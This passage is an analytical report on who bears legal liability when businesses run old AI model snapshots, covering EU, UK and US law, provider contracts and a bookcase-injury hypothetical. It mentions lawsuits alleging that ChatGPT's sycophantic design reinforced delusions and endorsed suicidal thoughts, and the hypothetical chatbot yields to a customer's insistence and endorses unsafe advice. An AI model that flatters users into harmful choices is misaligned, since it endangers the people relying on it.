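American states have concentrated on reports to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law creates a directive to business customers, so an incident gives a company using a pinned snapshot no new duty to switch.

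The US government has shown it can get a model withdrawn without a law written for the purpose. Its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and the model came back with a fix that reached pinned businesses automatically. This worked better than most airworthiness directives do at getting a correction to every customer. But the controls were a response to a single model and gave customers no time to prepare. They also worked through a company that still controlled all access to the model, and companies less often have that control over a two-year-old snapshot with fine-tuned copies and reserved capacity.

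Soares reports that US lawmakers are proposing an AI "kill switch", which would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. Hosts can already do this on their own machines. The proposal would make the most difference at resellers and on reserved capacity, where this ability is missing today, if its drafters extended it that far. But it is meant for extreme cases and wouldn't help a business whose snapshot has an ordinary flaw that the provider corrected two versions ago, because that business needs a notice describing the flaw and a date to act by.

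## Who is responsible when an old snapshot causes harm?

An injured person will most likely sue the business whose product gave the harmful reply, and that business's contracts will probably leave it with most of the cost. Under new European Union rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the injured person can also claim compensation from the model's provider. None of the court cases described below involves a pinned snapshot, so the answer depends mostly on legal texts that courts have yet to apply.

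Legal liability is different from blame. A shop may owe compensation for a flaw it had never heard of, and the provider may owe nothing even if it knew about the flaw and kept quiet. The rules that protect an injured customer are also much stricter than the rules on how the companies divide the cost.

### What the EU's new rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It imposes strict liability, which means a company owes compensation for damage from a defective product even if nobody there was careless. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

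Only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. Lost money on its own doesn't count, so the furniture shop's refund problem falls outside these rules. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a similar example, a bad career tip from a language model.

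A customer who relied on a false promise of a refund would have to bring a claim against the shop under ordinary contract or consumer law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot wrongly said the passenger could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people, but the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's.

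The European Union's Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), counts software as a product. According to recital 13, one of the introductory notes that guide courts in reading the Directive, this includes software that customers only reach through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. But the same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book.

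It is unclear whether EU product liability law covers a chatbot's advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's reply should be treated the same way. An injured person could answer that the fault lies in the program that wrote the reply, and that recital 13 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive names AI systems as products.

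### Claims against the customer, the provider and the reseller

The business customer is probably the manufacturer of its own chatbot. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes any company that develops a product, has somebody else develop it, or puts its own name on it. The Directive doesn't apply to services as such, so a shop could argue that its chat window is part of a service. But the Directive does cover products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business.

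The model is then a component of the chatbot, and the provider is liable as the component's manufacturer if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. Liability is joint and several, so the injured person can claim the whole amount from either company. The companies then have to agree on how to split it.

A reseller that is just a distributor becomes liable only if an injured person asks it to identify a liable company established in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. But a reseller that brings a model onto the EU market from outside would be an importer, which is liable in the same way as a manufacturer. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries, so whether Amazon or Microsoft counts as an importer may depend on which company first supplied the snapshot in the EU. A reseller that sells a model under its own name could also count as the manufacturer.

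No contract can limit these claims. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), terms of service and limitation clauses "are not where this exposure is controlled". Such terms still matter between the companies, which can't claim under the Directive for their own losses.

The Directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person's claim looks plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany will go further and let courts order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not being sued. A customer suing a German shop might then obtain the provider's tests of the old snapshot.

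### When is an old snapshot defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7, the release of a better product or an update is not enough to make the older one defective, so an injured person can't prove a defect just by pointing to the newer snapshot's higher safety scores.

The Directive's definition of control helps the injured person. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates, itself or through another company. This seems to fit a hosted snapshot. OpenAI has promised not to change a snapshot's weights, but it can change the filters around it, and the definition depends on what the manufacturer is able to do. On Bedrock, Anthropic could supply a corrected model through Amazon.

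A court judges a product by the safety people could expect on a particular date, which depends on whether the manufacturer keeps control of the product. For an ordinary product, it is the date the product reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, it is the date the product left the manufacturer's control. A snapshot that is still running might therefore have to meet present-day expectations.

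Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer in control also loses this defence if the defect is the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. For example, a health chatbot might be safe enough at launch, but a year later people discover a way of phrasing questions that makes it recommend dangerous doses. If the chatbot needed an update to stay safe and didn't get one, a manufacturer in control couldn't escape liability by showing that the problem arose after launch.

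Most flaws in a model's weights are there from the start, so the defence that a flaw arose later would usually not help the provider. The provider would instead have to show that nobody could have discovered the flaw, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Recital 52 applies that test to the whole period in which the provider controls the model, although the wording of Article 11 leaves some room for argument. Once a provider has published a system card showing that its new model fixes a weakness in the old one, it would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered that weakness before any later injuries.

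The hardest case is when the provider offers a fix and the business doesn't take it. According to recital 51, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond its control, for example because the product's owner didn't install it. Providers will surely rely on this. But under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced because someone else's failure also contributed to the damage. A court can reduce it for the injured person's own fault, such as carelessly failing to install an update (recital 55), but a visitor to the shop's website has no update to install.

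A court would therefore have to decide whether the provider could have installed the fix itself. The maker of a smart television can't make its owner install an update, but Google has redirected requests for an old model to a newer one. A provider would reply that redirecting breaks its promise to customers who pinned a snapshot. Both arguments are reasonable, and the EU Directive doesn't settle which should win. It also doesn't require anyone to issue updates. According to Recital 31, that duty belongs in the Cyber Resilience Act, which mostly excludes hosted models.

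### Snapshots released before 9 December 2026

The new rules apply to products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026 (the original text said "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026). Earlier products stay under the 1985 law. That appears to include snapshots such as GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, though lawyers have long disagreed about whether the 1985 law covers software at all.

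However, the business customer's chatbot is also a product, so its launch date matters as well as the snapshot's date. If a company launches a chatbot in February 2027 on a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o, which Microsoft will still be hosting, the new rules apply to the chatbot even though the weights date from 2024, and the company would be strictly liable for it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would also be liable for a component it first supplied under the old law.

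It is also unclear when a hosted snapshot is first supplied. For physical goods, EU guidance counts each item separately, so a toaster made in 2027 is a new product even if the design is from 2020. A hosted snapshot has no separate items, so a provider could argue that it supplied the snapshot once, on release day, while a claimant could argue that it supplied the snapshot again to each new customer.

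A later change can bring an older product under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification". If product safety law doesn't set its own threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The law firm Jones Day writes that a "substantial modification or update" may bring a product under the rules, but according to the recitals an ordinary update doesn't count as a new product.

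Under that test, a new filter on the host's servers would rarely count, since its purpose is to lower the risk. Moving the shop's chatbot to a newly released snapshot might count for the chatbot, and the new snapshot would itself come under the new rules.

Liability is harder to assign when a business has fine-tuned the model. Computer Weekly suggests that training an AI on a company's own data could turn that company into a manufacturer. This applies only if the modification is outside the original manufacturer's control, and a provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers has clearly agreed to it. The provider might therefore remain liable too. A business that did count as the modifier could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected, but that would be difficult to prove about a model's weights.

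These dates give businesses an incentive to stay on old snapshots. A business with an old chatbot on an old snapshot may be outside the new rules as long as it makes no important changes, and moving to a safer snapshot could bring it under them. The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems creates the same incentive.

### National laws and the UK proposal

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had work under way, and 13, including France and Spain, reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. In Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, the government had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability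 Directive* (2026).

Until a country passes its law, an injured person there can't sue a private company under the Directive alone, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

The national versions also differ. Finland's draft leaves out the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, whereas Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it. A provider that could not have known about a flaw in an old snapshot might therefore be liable to a customer in Finland but not to one in Sweden.

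Claims for harm that the Directive leaves out, such as lost money or discrimination, depend on other national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old EU rules. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) whether the definition of a product should cover software. On 8 October 2026, it proposed including software. Its *Product liability* defines products to include AI systems "supplied digitally" and proposes a presumption of defect in cases with exceptional difficulties of proof. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January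 2027 and the final report is due late that year, after which Parliament would have to act. Northern Ireland has to implement the EU Directive.

Until then, someone misled by a chatbot in England would probably have to rely on contract or negligence law. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft legal statement on how English law treats false statements by chatbots, including the rules on careless advice that causes financial loss.

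### American courts and AI models

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to products but not services. The best-known test so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. A mother blamed her son's death on the design of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. The defendants argued, in a filing quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), that product liability law does not cover ideas or services like the app.

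In May 2025 the judge let the design claims go ahead. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read this as agreement that the app was a product, because the alleged harm came from design defects. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the judge decided only whether the mother's allegations were enough for the case to continue, and it settled before she had to prove them.

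The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The mother had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. This part of the case is the most relevant to businesses that build on a provider's model, but a provider that only sells API access does much less than Google allegedly did. A claimant against such a provider would probably have to show that the model was defective or that the provider helped design the product around it.

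Most of the newer cases are against OpenAI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that ChatGPT had a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Five of the first eight cases concern deaths, including those of two teenagers, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026). OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and if the court accepts that description, the product claims could fail. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families were still fighting the coordinated case around the start of December.

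Other suits are at a similarly early stage. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue despite a related case in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT can't be a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). That same month, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

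All of these concern apps that the defendant ran for the public. The law firm Anderson Kill makes the same point about *Garcia* and the first ChatGPT death case. In both, the developer wrote the system prompt, chose the version and dealt directly with the person harmed. When a shop uses a pinned snapshot in its chat window, the shop writes the system prompt and chooses the version, and the provider may never have heard of the person harmed.

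American law has some older rules that fit the problem. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, describes a duty to warn after a sale. The duty depends on whether the seller knows of a substantial risk, can identify the users, and can reach them with a warning they can act on, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them. A lawnmower manufacturer may not know who owns its old machines, but a model host has an account for every business calling a snapshot, so it would have difficulty claiming that it couldn't warn them.

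Not every state accepts this duty to warn, and courts would first have to treat the model as a product or apply the same reasoning in a negligence case. Under the *Restatement*, sellers have no general duty to recall a product unless a law or regulator requires a recall or they start one and do it carelessly. A provider might therefore have to warn businesses about an old snapshot but not have to switch it off.

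### What the contracts say

The standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon leave most of the risk with the customer. In the versions published in 2025, each company limited its liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous year. OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation, and otherwise supplied them "as is". It also required customers to cover claims against OpenAI arising from the applications they had built. Anthropic made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suited their use.

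All four companies promise to defend customers in some copyright or other intellectual property cases. Amazon's promise for generated output covers its own models, and other companies' models on Bedrock come with those companies' terms. These promises don't cover a shop's customer who is injured by a bad reply.

The only deadline the 2025 terms set for moving to a safer snapshot is retirement. The closest equivalent to a safety deadline is in Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI services. To keep that protection, customers of Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models must put certain safeguards in place, such as an instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright, filters for protected material, and tests whose results they keep. Under Microsoft's 2025 documentation, customers normally have six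 months from publication to implement a new requirement. A customer that asks Microsoft for help with a claim must show that it complied.

Microsoft's contract sets a compliance deadline. A customer that misses it keeps the model but loses Microsoft's help if somebody sues over copyright. The deadline doesn't address safety, and a customer can meet it without changing its snapshot. But a provider could use the same method for safety by agreeing to share the cost of injury claims with any customer that stops using a flawed snapshot within six months of a fix notice. The standard terms described here contain no such offer, and a provider would have to start issuing fix notices before it could make one.

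How far these contracts bind the companies after an injury depends on national law. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that has compensated the injured person can seek money from the other liable companies. The Directive expressly allows small software suppliers to contract out of such claims. A shop could argue that this implies a large provider can't do the same. The provider could reply that the Directive bans only limits on liability to the injured person and leaves other limits to each country. Several countries also restrict how far standard terms can exclude liability, even between businesses.

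Many US states don't let a business sue in tort (the law of wrongful harm) for purely financial loss from a faulty product. A shop that lost money because an old snapshot generated promises of refunds would generally have to rely on its contract to recover the loss.

### A chatbot and a bookcase

Suppose the furniture shop buys an old snapshot through a reseller for €500 a month. The snapshot tends to give in to insistent customers, which the provider has corrected in a newer one. A customer asks the shop's chatbot whether she has to fix her new bookcase to the wall. It tells her she does, but she replies that she rents her flat, can't drill, and is sure it will be fine. The chatbot then agrees with her. The bookcase falls and breaks her wrist, and she loses €20,000 in medical costs and earnings.

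We also assume that the new EU rules are in force where she lives and cover both the chatbot and the snapshot, and that the court accepts bad advice as a defect. The court might reduce her compensation because she ignored the assembly leaflet, so we take €20,000 as the amount left after any reduction.

If nobody had told the shop about the flaw, she could claim the full €20,000 from the shop or from the provider. She would probably choose the shop, because its name is on the chat window. Not knowing about the flaw would not protect the shop, but it could try to recover some of the money from the provider. If the court divided responsibility equally but capped the provider's share at a year's fees, the shop would get back at most €6,000 and lose at least €14,000. The provider might not be able to rely on the reseller's cap if it has no direct contract with the shop, but resellers often make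 customers accept the provider's terms as well.

Suppose instead that the shop had received a retirement notice that set a date three months away and gave no reason, and the bookcase fell in the second month. Her claim would be the same. The provider could say that it had told the shop to move, but it had also said the snapshot would keep working for another month, so the shop had no reason to hurry. A court might expect the shop to have started testing by then and increase its share a little, but the result would probably be close to the first one.

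The companies would split the loss differently if the shop had left a fix notice from the provider unread for two months, and the notice had described the habit, listed advice about physical safety as an affected use and told customers to move within two weeks. The injured customer could still claim from the shop. She could probably sue the provider too, but it would argue that it could not control whether the shop installed the fix. Whoever paid her first, the shop would probably end up bearing all or nearly all of the €20,000. The provider might still owe a share if the danger was grave and the provider had kept serving the snapshot long after its own deadline.

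In this last version, if the provider sent the notice to the reseller and the reseller didn't pass it on, the shop again has no warning. The shop would have a complaint against the reseller, but the cap on the reseller's liability would limit what it could recover.

| What the shop received | Whom the injured customer can claim from | Who probably bears the loss in the end | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
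| No notice | Shop or provider | Mostly the shop, because of the cap | Whether the cap protects a large provider |
| Retirement date only | Shop or provider | Mostly the shop, as above | Whether a notice without a reason counts against the shop |
| Fix notice that it ignored | The shop, and probably the provider | The shop | Whether a host that could have switched the snapshot off can say that installing the fix was beyond its control |

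Strict liability might not apply to older snapshots in the EU, or to chatbots in American states whose courts call them services. Where it doesn't apply, the injured customer would have to prove carelessness, and the fix notice would matter much more. A shop that had received no warning and had tested its chatbot sensibly might not have been careless. To recover from the provider instead, the customer would have to show that it owed her a duty even though it had never dealt with her, and she might get nothing. If the shop had ignored a fix notice, her case against it would be strong.

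### Who knew, and who could act

Blame depends on what each company knew and what it could have done. The provider usually knows most about a flaw in the weights, because it tests its models and compares each one with the next. It can also do the most about the flaw, by adding a filter, warning customers or retiring the snapshot. Its best defense is that it doesn't know what businesses have built, so it can't easily judge how much harm the flaw could do. A model's habit of agreeing with people, for example, is more dangerous in a tool that gives medical advice than in one that suggests slogans. The provider can fairly cite this uncertainty as a reason not to switch off a snapshot overnight, but it should still tell customers about the flaw.

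A reseller normally learns about a flaw from the provider, so its main responsibility is to pass warnings on quickly to customers that only it can reach. If it runs the model itself, it should also install the provider's filters. A reseller takes on more responsibility if it keeps selling a snapshot for months after the provider has retired it, because it chose to do so and earns money from those sales.

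Of the three, only the business customer knows exactly what its chatbot is for. It can test the risky cases and limit what the model may do without a person's approval. An aircraft's operator is primarily responsible for complying with directives, but it can look up every one of them. There is no such list for model snapshots. It is reasonable to expect a hospital with its own technical staff to compare system cards, but not to expect the owner of a furniture shop to know they exist.

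A business that pins a snapshot accepts the flaws it could have found by testing, but it is less convincing to say that it accepts a flaw only the provider had seen. Blaming providers too heavily has a practical drawback, though. If every old snapshot carried a growing legal risk, providers would retire them sooner, and businesses with good reasons to keep using them would have less time to test a replacement.

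Providers may also worry that a fix notice would be used against them in court. In the EU, a recall or other safety measure is one of the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether a product is defective, although according to recital 34 it doesn't by itself create a presumption of a defect. American federal courts don't admit a repair made after an injury as proof of a defect, but that rule doesn't protect a fix released before the injury, which is the usual order with an old snapshot. A provider that sends no notice avoids creating one piece of evidence, but it may still have to disclose its test results, and it can't argue that the customer ignored a notice.
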